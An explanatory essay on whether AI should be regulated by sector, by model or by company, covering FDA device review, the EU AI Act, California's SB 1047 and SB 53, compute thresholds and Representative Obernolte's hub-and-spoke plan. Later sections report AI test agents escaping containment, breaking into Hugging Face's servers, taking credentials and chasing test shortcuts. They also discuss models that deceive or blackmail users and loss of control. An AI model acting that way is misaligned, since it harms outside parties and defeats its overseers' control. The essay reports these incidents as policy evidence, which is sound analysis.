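# Regulating AI by Sector or by Model, and the Proposal to License Applications

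## What can AI rules regulate: the model, the company or the use?

AI regulation is the body of laws, agency rules and official standards that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of it comes from agencies that oversaw their fields long before AI was used in them. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) lists three among other examples: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices, the Department of Transportation oversees self-driving cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines AI in hiring. The European Union also regulates particular uses of AI, and has added duties that apply to AI models themselves, however they are used. Some American scholars would instead put the duties on the companies that spend the most on AI, roughly as governments supervise large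 banks.

The disagreement over whether to regulate AI by sector or by model grew out of a change in the technology. Most older AI systems did one job, but the models behind products such as ChatGPT do many, and companies can build the same model into a medical product, a trading program and a coding tool. An agency that approves the medical product has approved only that use of the model, which leaves open who examines everything else the model can do. To address this, the campaign group ControlAI has proposed a licence for each application. The proposal is aimed at members of Congress who would leave AI to the sector agencies.

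### From the training run to the user

Suppose a hospital wants a program that drafts replies to patients' questions. The work starts at a model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which collects a vast amount of text and trains a language model on it using thousands of specialised chips. Software hides words in the text, the model guesses them, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its next guesses slightly better. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance what the model is for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call this training method self-supervision and consider it perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models.

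At this stage the developer controls almost everything, including the data, the amount of computing, the safety tests, and whether and how to release the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can later change the model or cut off a customer, but it gives up that power if it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Another company may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case perhaps old exchanges between nurses and patients. Wang and colleagues point out that this company need not know how the developer built the original, and that the developer need not know what the fine-tuning is for.

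An application developer turns the model into a product. It writes the instructions that accompany every question, connects the model to patient records, and decides which replies a nurse must approve before they go out. The hospital, which EU law calls the deployer, decides which staff use the program and for which patients. The nurse controls only what she types, though that can change the model's behaviour a good deal.

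Real chains are often longer or shorter than this one. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count seven stages, with chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers coming before the model developer. One firm can also fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and sells ChatGPT, the application it builds on them.

### A tumour detector and a general-purpose model

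Lunit INSIGHT MMG is software that reads mammograms. According to the FDA's *Indications for Use* for the device, it helps physicians find, locate and characterise areas suspicious for breast cancer, on images from compatible machines, after the physician has finished a first reading alone. A use this narrow makes it clear what to test. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG (v1.1.10)* (2026), a copy of the FDA record for a version that the agency cleared in April 2026, reports a test on 2,412 mammograms from 28 American imaging facilities. The score was the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The device had to score above 0.903 and scored 0.9104.

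No comparable exam exists for a model that can write code, answer medical questions and, given access to a brokerage account, trade shares. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that companies can build into many different products. Evaluators can test such a model for broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, but Wang and colleagues find the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". Fine-tuning and prompting weaken that link further, since either can make the same model behave quite differently.

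The two cases also differ in who can foresee harm. The developer of a mammogram reader knows where it will be used and usually works closely with the buyer, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the products that other firms will make from it.

### Where the rules attach

Sector-specific regulation covers applications and the people who deploy them. A hospital's program may be regulated by the FDA, a trading program by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a program that screens job applicants by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, even if all three run on one model. Some laws regulate uses across many sectors, as Colorado's AI Act of 2024 does for "high-risk" systems.

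Model-level regulation applies to the general-purpose model and its developer. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of all such models have some obligations. The Act presumes that the models with the largest training runs pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

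Entity-based regulation applies to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who favour this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that would cover any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered firm's duties can include conduct that has little to do with any single model's properties, such as how it guards secret algorithms or vets new staff. They can also apply to a model that never becomes a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model in-house and uses it to make money on the financial markets. They compare their approach to American financial regulation, where many of a bank's obligations depend on its size, whereas drug law starts from the individual drug.

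### How intended use decides which rules apply

A sector agency needs some way to tell which products it regulates, and product law has long relied on intended use. The FDA's 2021 rule, *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"*, sets out what evidence the agency can use to decide whether a company intends its product to be a drug or a device.

The regulation for devices, *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), defines intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label, not by their private state of mind. Advertising, spoken claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all show that intent, as can the seller's knowledge that customers use the product for something the label never mentions. But if the FDA has already authorised a device, the firm does not acquire a new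 intended use solely because it knows that health professionals use the device in a new way. Intended use can also change after the first sale, and a distributor who means the product for a different purpose must supply labelling to match.

The EU's term is "intended purpose", and its definition depends more on the maker's own words. It means the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The idea comes from EU product safety law, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* suggests that it may largely determine where the AI Act's heaviest duties apply. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the declared purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely.

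Both definitions suit software that reads mammograms. But a general-purpose model usually gets a specific purpose only when someone builds an application with it, and the company building the application has a large say in how to describe it. That leaves room for regulatory arbitrage, in which a company gets its product under lighter rules without changing its substance.

### Why laws count FLOP

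Model-level rules also need a trigger, and most lawmakers have settled on the amount of arithmetic used in training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and an amendment added a second condition, that the training computation cost at least $100 million.

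FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, while FLOP/s measures a computer's speed. A data centre that sustains 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 29 days to reach the EU threshold, and one twice as fast would perform the same total in half the time. Experts have confused the two in print. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, describe SB 1047's threshold as operations "per second", which would make it a limit on the computer rather than the training run.

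Training computation serves as a proxy for a model's capability, which is much harder to measure. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the main reasons for using it. Among models of a given type, those trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and regulators can define, measure and check the amount fairly easily. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can use computation to estimate capability before there is a model to test. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting model, so a regulator who can see the chips and energy going into a run can roughly predict how well the model will perform.

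Training computation has become a less reliable proxy since lawmakers adopted it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves on many tasks when it gets more computing time to work through a question, and a count of training FLOP leaves out that later computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini, a much smaller version, would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, although it could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and computation during use, but describes this measure as imperfect.

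A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated. Training computation for the leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, so a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models soon covers many more. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, while SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in 2025, requires only a yearly reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes. Regulators also rely on developers to report their own totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain had an independent technical means of checking them.

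### What a law can demand

A rule covering a model, a company or a use can require disclosure or registration. Disclosure obliges a company to publish information about its system. Registration obliges it to file information with the government, usually before it starts the activity. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) likens registration to ticking a box and says it lets officials learn who is doing what and respond if something goes wrong. For example, people who agree to act for a foreign government in the United States must register with the Justice Department within ten days, and can be fined or imprisoned if they wilfully fail to do so.

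A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the FDA its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label. It must then wait while the agency reviews them and sometimes inspects the manufacturer. By contrast, a company that only has to register can generally operate once it has done so. Official names don't reliably distinguish the two systems. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but this is effectively licensing because the agency weighs the costs and benefits of each one before approving it.

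In an audit, someone checks whether a system meets a rule or standard, before or after release. An audit can stand alone or be a condition of a licence. Under liability, a company needs no permission to release its product, but a court may order it to pay if the product injures someone. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the prospect of paying also encourages companies to take care beforehand. They consider prevention more valuable where harm is hard to undo, but it requires regulators to predict the harm and risks restricting too much. Liability lets the law develop from experience, though people are injured in the meantime.

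A licence can apply to a model, a company or a use. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed that dominant technology platforms should need a licence to operate. The White House has moved away from the idea. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation notes that the order also ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. In practice, developers may have less choice than the order suggests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models, the most capable of their time, on criteria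 it has not specified.

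## Why do many lawmakers want AI regulated sector by sector?

In December 2024, a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in the US House of Representatives published a report on how Congress should handle AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force. One of the report's seven principles was that the agencies already responsible for medicine, finance and other fields should regulate AI in those fields, using their existing authority.

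Obernolte has pressed Congress to act on that principle ever since. ControlAI offers its application licence as a reply to "some Congressional leaders" who favour sector-by-sector regulation, but it doesn't name them. Obernolte is the clearest example, though ControlAI may have meant others.

### The House task force

According to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024), Obernolte and his colleagues told reporters that they preferred sector rules to universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes. Obernolte thought it foolish for Congress to assume that it knew enough about AI to settle the matter in one big bill. He wanted lawmakers to look for harms that no existing rule or agency covered, and to deal with them in "bite-sized pieces". He also said that many investors feared what Washington might do, and he hoped a bipartisan report would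 reassure them.

Obernolte also argued that AI is "already largely regulated" in the United States, despite what Americans may fear, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). This argument has considerable merit. A law against discrimination in hiring applies whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. Regulators were applying existing rules on employment, credit, housing and public benefits to software that made or guided decisions years before ChatGPT. A general AI statute would often repeat what those rules already require.

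According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the task force proposed a shared federal hub that would offer expertise, data and risk assessments to all agencies, so that none would have to master AI alone. The agencies would keep their specialisms and pool what they learned. For finance, the members wanted rules that stay the same whether or not a firm uses AI, reasoning that financial regulators already understand their markets and how firms use AI in them. In their chapter on civil rights, the members made it a condition that sector regulators have the resources and knowledge to reduce the risks that AI creates in their fields (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*).

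### The hub and the spokes

On 5 February 2026 Obernolte told a policy summit in Washington how he would turn these ideas into law. Whitford (2026), in *US Representative Obernolte calls for ‘hub and spoke’ AI legislation*, reports that he contrasted his plan with the "centralized" approach of the European Union. The hub in his plan is CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models and develops standards, and the spokes are the sector agencies.

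CAISI would build what Obernolte called a "regulatory toolbox" and give it to any agency that has to regulate software. He had described the toolbox more fully in a speech the year before, which Nextgov/FCW covered in *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation*. It would include methods for testing and evaluating AI, regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out risky systems) and pools of technical staff that agencies could draw on. He said that nobody could expect all the sector regulators to be experts on AI, and that without shared tools each would have to develop the same ones itself.

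For example, if a company built a medical device on a general-purpose model, CAISI might supply a method for measuring how often the model invents facts. The FDA would then decide what rate is acceptable for that device and whether the company may sell it, and CAISI would have no role in approval. Obernolte also wants Congress to establish CAISI in law and specify which parts of AI regulation belong to the federal government and which the states may keep.

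He argues that the agencies should make the decision because risk depends on context. He told the summit that the same model could be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and "completely benign" in a video game. A regulator who had to pass or fail the model itself could not set a standard that suited both uses, because one strict enough for the pacemaker would be far too strict for the game.

This argument is strong when the concern is products that fail at their jobs, since a malfunctioning pacemaker can kill, while a malfunctioning game character only annoys the player. It is weaker when the harm comes from abilities that neither product was meant to offer. If the model can break into computer networks, and the game lets players talk to it freely, the game may be easier to misuse than the pacemaker.

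### The FDA's record

To support his plan, Obernolte said that the FDA had already issued "thousands of permits" for AI in medical devices, probably the riskiest use anyone could think of, according to MeriTalk. The agency's own list is shorter. After it was updated in March 2026, a month after the speech, the trade publication MedTech Dive put the total at more than 1,400 devices since 1995. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 in September. The official list, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not comprehensive, because the agency finds the devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The true number is probably higher, but the list only supports a claim of well over a thousand.

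About three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are for radiology, like Lunit's mammogram reader. Mesko found that 1,553 of the 1,614 had come through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 21 had gone through premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. So most of the AI that the FDA has authorised carries moderate risk by the agency's own classification, and Obernolte's pacemaker is far from typical.

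None of the devices on the September list used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, or ran on a large language model. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) had found the same in June. The FDA did give "breakthrough" status in March to a RecovryAI application that patients use directly, but that status does not authorise a company to sell its product.

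Obernolte's figure therefore shows that a sector agency can handle AI that does one job, but not yet that it can handle products built on general-purpose models, because the FDA is still working out how to judge them. In 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments until 19 October. One idea in the paper, based on how doctors train and sit examinations, is that a company would first test its device against benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings. The agency also asked how it should treat the models on which these devices are built.

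A supporter of sector rules could reasonably reply that an empty list is a good sign, because the FDA should not let through a kind of product it doesn't know how to test. That argument applies only to products that need FDA review, and much health software doesn't.

### Why a model makes a poor target

Wang and colleagues make a more careful case for Obernolte's point about context. They compare AI built for one task with general-purpose AI, find four differences that matter to regulators, and conclude that rules should normally apply to uses of AI.

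Lawmakers who favor this approach begin with how varied AI's uses are. Programs that score borrowers, rank job applicants or screen tenants all help someone make a decision about a person. They raise the same worries about discrimination, privacy and explanation, so a legislature can write one set of rules for all of them. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write a children's story, draft a court filing or produce computer code. The story might be unsuitable for children, the filing might expose a client's secrets, and the code might let in hackers. A rule that covers the model can't address these details, because the uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

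Testing is also harder, because scores for broad abilities are a poor guide to performance on real tasks. For that reason, Wang and colleagues criticise California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or help to cause critical harm. They argue that nobody can judge this well from the model alone, because the risk depends so much on who uses it, how a company builds it into a product and what checks the surrounding organisation has in place.

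General-purpose AI also raises problems in areas of law that older systems rarely touched. Companies now face copyright suits over the text and images their models produce, and libel suits over falsehoods. Criminals use cloned voices for fraud. Security specialists worry that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Lawyers and officials have spent decades building separate rules for each of these problems. Copyright lawyers have tests for originality and fair use, while biosecurity officials rely on precaution and on controlling dangerous materials. Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI framework would push aside the people who understand each problem best. Their argument is a stronger version of the task force's claim that agencies know their fields, because it applies even to problems that generative AI has made much worse.

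The last difference concerns responsibility. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and they don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. The developer of a general-purpose model can make a similar defence. Under American product law, the supplier of a part is liable if the part is defective, if building it into the larger product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in that work. This doctrine assumes that a court can tell the part from the product. Fine-tuning changes the part itself, so a court would have to work out who altered what and whether the alteration caused the injury.

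That difficulty is as much an argument against a purely sectoral system as for one, because a sector agency deals with the company that sells the application, and that company may know little about how the model was made. Wang and colleagues don't want to excuse the model developers, who are few, have great market power and keep control of the core of the system.

### Three recommendations, with an exception

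The first recommendation is to aim rules at applications and their consequences. Wang and colleagues illustrate the alternative, regulating by technique, with the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covers only plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations and selecting the useful ones. These crops had similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks, but the law did not cover them. A law based on training computation would encourage similar workarounds. It can miss a misinformation bot that takes little computing to train and cover a harmless climate model that needs a great deal.

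The example is a good warning about technical definitions, though rules based on intended use leave room for regulatory arbitrage too.

The second recommendation is to make technical features of a model the trigger for regulation only as a last resort. Wang and colleagues set three conditions:

- Rules on use must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk must be severe and plausible, and must come from the technology itself.
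- The benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms.

Their example of the first condition is nuclear power, where governments control the fuel and the plant in advance because suing after a meltdown would be too late. They think general-purpose AI may pose comparable risks, such as bioweapons and the loss of control over advanced systems. For such catastrophic risks, they accept that the state may have to regulate the technology before any harm appears. Their paper therefore supports sector rules as the normal method but makes an exception for the dangers that most worry people who want rules on models.

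In their third recommendation, Wang and colleagues ask regulators to look beyond AI. A bioweapon needs someone with bad intentions, an idea, a genome, a living pathogen grown from that genome, tests and a way to spread the pathogen. They call such a sequence a risk chain. At each link, an obstacle such as lack of knowledge, cost or the need for a laboratory may stop the attacker. They want regulators to list these obstacles, work out which existing laws depend on them, and then ask which obstacles AI weakens.

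A model that explains the biology well reduces the training an attacker needs, but the attacker still has to get the materials and equipment. Screening orders for biological materials, or licensing the researchers who handle the most dangerous agents, might therefore protect the public better than regulating the model. This approach depends on the necessary materials and equipment staying hard to get, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AI might find a way to make a weapon from ingredients that nobody controls.

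### Support from the White House

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed with Obernolte at a House hearing on 14 January 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that he called for a "use case sector-specific approach" and rejected a single set of rules for all AI. He said the FDA should keep regulating companies that develop AI for medical diagnosis, and the Federal Aviation Administration should keep regulating those that develop drones.

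In March the administration put this view in writing in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) attributes the framework to Kratsios and David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI. They asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, but to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. They also asked Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development. If Congress did both, neither the states nor a new federal agency would regulate how companies train their models. For the most capable models, they recommended only that national security agencies acquire the skill to understand them and plan for any dangers in consultation with the developers. The administration's voluntary testing scheme came three months later.

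### Sector rules in other countries

Britain had also chosen to leave AI to its existing regulators. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, praised the policy as adaptable and close to the facts of each case, and recommended that the government keep and strengthen it. The paper also recommended that the state's AI Safety Institute remain a technical body without regulatory powers, whose tools and findings regulators could use. Obernolte later proposed a similar role for CAISI.

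But in 2024 British ministers did not think sector rules were enough. They were drafting a separate bill on frontier AI, which press reports said would make companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding. The institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and it was still testing advanced models in July 2026. The Congressional Research Service, in a survey of approaches abroad, groups Britain with the United States as countries that have so far taken a "measured approach", and contrasts both with the EU and its broad AI Act.

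Many other governments rely on older institutions too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed laws, guidance and strategies as they stood at the end of July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Four in five of the bodies responsible for general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. Legal duties fell mostly on deployers and buyers of AI, online platforms, and firms that a regulator already supervised. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

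Only 22 percent of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, none of the governments legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluated models had the power to act on what they found.

These figures measure reliance on inherited institutions, which is not quite the same as reliance on sector rules. A privacy regulator, for instance, may be decades old and cover the whole economy. The figures also can't show that the method works, because most of these governments had little choice. The frontier companies are mainly in the United States and China, and Schwab and colleagues point out that a country without one must govern models made by firms "it cannot license or tax". Congress, by contrast, has jurisdiction over many of those firms.

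### Agencies short of money and powers

Sector-by-sector regulation depends on how well agencies carry it out. When Obernolte presented the task force's report, he said that regulators were already doing the job but needed tools and resources, including money. Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) noted that Congress was then preparing a stopgap budget that would keep important technology agencies underfunded.

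The hub, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lost 400 employees in 2025, according to Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. When Subramanyam raised the cuts at the January hearing, Kratsios said he was unfamiliar with them. Kratsios praised NIST's work on standards but did not endorse Obernolte's plan to write CAISI into law. The administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget, but the congressional spending committees voted to raise it.

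By September 2024 the British government had set aside £400 million for a central body, the AI Safety Institute, up to the end of the decade, and £10 million to help existing regulators build their skills. The Tony Blair Institute and its partners found that many of those regulators had too few staff who understood AI and too little legal power.

A lack of legal authority is the harder problem, and it affects even the FDA, which both Obernolte and Kratsios cite as their example. The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including programs for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records, and some that advise clinicians. A hospital can use a general-purpose model for many of these jobs without FDA oversight.

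The agency's procedures are also designed for devices that change little after approval, while AI products change often. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan of expected changes with their application and then make those changes without applying again. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA specify what further powers it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress later ordered the FDA to assess whether it can properly monitor these devices once they are in use. Some stakeholders think the FDA's existing powers are enough.

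Obernolte's toolbox would help with expertise, because CAISI can lend an agency its tests and engineers, but CAISI can't give an agency legal authority. Where an agency's powers fall short, Congress has to extend them by statute, and it may need a separate statute for each agency. Lawmakers who choose sector rules to avoid a big AI bill could therefore have to pass many bills instead.

### Harms that belong to no sector

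Some uses of AI have no regulator. Educational software had none in Britain in 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute's paper. Misinformation, by contrast, spans health care, online safety and other fields, so no single agency can deal with all of it.

The most serious cases may involve no regulated product. A person who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using a medical device or a financial service. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents undergoing tests of their abilities took unauthorised actions against real systems and people. An agency that approves medical software or trading programs would have had no reason to be involved. Schwab and colleagues argue that a developer determines such capabilities when it trains the model, that every product built on the model inherits them, and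 that no single application reveals them.

Obernolte himself no longer relies on sector agencies alone. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would place safety duties directly on the companies that train the most capable models.

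## Why do others want rules on the general-purpose model itself?

A sector agency first encounters a general-purpose model when a company brings it a product built on one. Supporters of model-level regulation argue that this is too late for the worst dangers, and that sometimes no company ever brings such a product to an agency. Many of them would keep the sector rules and add duties for the model's developer, whose choices during training affect every product built on the model.

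### Too many uses to list

Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told the industry committee of the Canadian House of Commons that general-purpose models should be regulated directly. He gave the example of ChatGPT, which people might use in health care today, space exploration tomorrow and software engineering the day after. He said that nobody could count all the uses of such a model, and that regulating them one at a time was a "losing game of whac-a-mole", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

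The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposes a central regulator that would sort models into tiers by signs of capability and put heavier duties on the higher tiers. It was responding to companies such as Nvidia and IBM, which had suggested that existing regulators oversee AI in their own industries. The group accepts that this made sense when nearly all AI systems did one job, because officials could identify the riskiest jobs and hold the systems that did them to higher standards. But it argues that people can misuse a model such as GPT-4 in many fields, that progress is unusually fast, and that a future system might escape human control.

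The length of the list matters little by itself. The FDA works without a list of every drug that chemists might invent, because a company has to come to the agency before it can sell a drug. A sector regulator can wait for a medical chatbot in the same way. This approach doesn't work as well for harmful uses that never become products, because people building a weapon won't apply for permission. Harris confined his argument to the more extreme risks. He told the committee that other problems do need rules on applications, and that the two kinds of rule are "deeply complementary".

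Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law on uses requires legislators to predict the main risks of each use. They expect powerful models to create new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, and doubt that generalist lawmakers with little time for AI will foresee them.

### Abilities that are dangerous in any sector

California enacted SB 53 in 2025 to regulate model developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), lawmakers were concerned that large models' capabilities pose catastrophic risks through misuse or malfunction. They named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

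None of these dangers is limited to one industry. Suppose a bank and a games studio buy coding assistants built on the same model. If the model can find security flaws in the bank's software, both assistants can find them in other people's software too. A financial regulator could make the bank restrict its assistant, but that wouldn't restrict the studio's. The model developer can add safeguards for all its customers at once, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring for signs of an attack.

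Wang and colleagues object that the risk depends on who uses a model and what safeguards surround it. The objection has some force for biological weapons, because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. It has less force for hacking, because an AI agent with internet access already has most of what it needs to break into a computer, which leaves fewer obstacles for other regulators to strengthen.

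Deception is an even harder case for sector rules. A model that tends to deceive people probably acquired the tendency during training, and users, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, can do little to detect it afterwards. They argue that rules on use make little sense when the danger is that a system might blackmail or defraud its own users.

Model-level rules also reach fewer companies. Caputo (2025) notes that rules for the largest training runs fall on big developers, which can best bear the cost, rather than on users. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier, while far more businesses use their models.

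### Harm before there is a product

A model can do damage before anyone builds an application with it. A foreign government that steals the weights can use the model for anything, and no declaration of intended use will bind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case in which an adversary steals a developer's poorly guarded but powerful algorithm, rather than a model, and uses it to train a model of its own.

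Developers also use their models inside the company, where an agency that reviews products would not see what happens. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model whose aims differ dangerously from its developer's. If the developer uses it to build newer models or to monitor the company's own security, the problem can spread well beyond the original model.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, during a test run by OpenAI. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents taking the test got out of their closed environment and reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the two companies were working together on the incident.

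*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises a technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered parts of OpenAI's own cloud. OpenAI attributes this to the agents trying to complete the test, and found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for similar shortcuts.

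Staff had seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the employees on call decided to let the test continue.

Two models took part. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The other, an internal research model, did most of the damage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, quotes OpenAI describing that model as "not intended for public release". About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them later joined the attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their models also broke into outside systems during testing.

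No sector agency had reason to examine the research model, because nobody had proposed a medical, financial or other use for it. The incident is therefore good evidence that serious harm can come before any application. It is weaker support for the model-level laws already in force. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and in LawAI's view the research model could not have triggered the Act's reporting duty on its own. Sol's involvement is the likelier reason OpenAI had to report. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control, or the theft of a frontier model's weights, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

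The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to test them against simulated attacks and misuse. OpenAI's agents escaped during a related kind of safety test, so a law that requires tests also needs to cover how companies contain the models during testing.

Hacking is already a crime, so an opponent of new rules might argue that they are unnecessary. LawAI's researchers think prosecutors have a plausible argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But a court would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and a company's responsibility for its agents. A prosecution would also begin only after the break-in.

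### Poor proxies and harmless uses

Someone who accepts all this may still doubt that officials can write a good rule. A law that covers only dangerous models needs a way to identify them, and the amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a less reliable sign of danger.

Counting the computation is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to settle. When one model writes text that another model learns from, does the computation used to write it count? If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, do they count the repeated work twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does everything it does from then on count as training? *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers may leave out repeated work and abandoned versions, they can keep a substantial part of the development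 process away from regulators.

Lawmakers could drop the proxy and name the dangerous abilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would discourage developers from looking for those abilities, because finding one in a model would bring its developer under the law. The public depends heavily on developers to look. Researchers also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and measurement is hardest during training, when the abilities are likely to emerge.

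LawAI gave a sensible defence of thresholds in its 2025 comments on a draft California report about frontier AI. In any field, a threshold rarely marks a sharp change in what it measures, but governments use thresholds because they keep a rule narrow. A computation threshold can be a reasonable way to decide which companies must answer questions, even if it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

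Critics also worry that a duty on the model will burden harmless uses, since it can affect every product built on that model. The maker of an app that writes bedtime stories may pay higher prices because the model developer has to test whether the model gives help with pathogens. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that when people treat AI as one object of regulation, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. It adds that many proposals look much less precise than their supporters suggest once the layers of the technology are considered separately.

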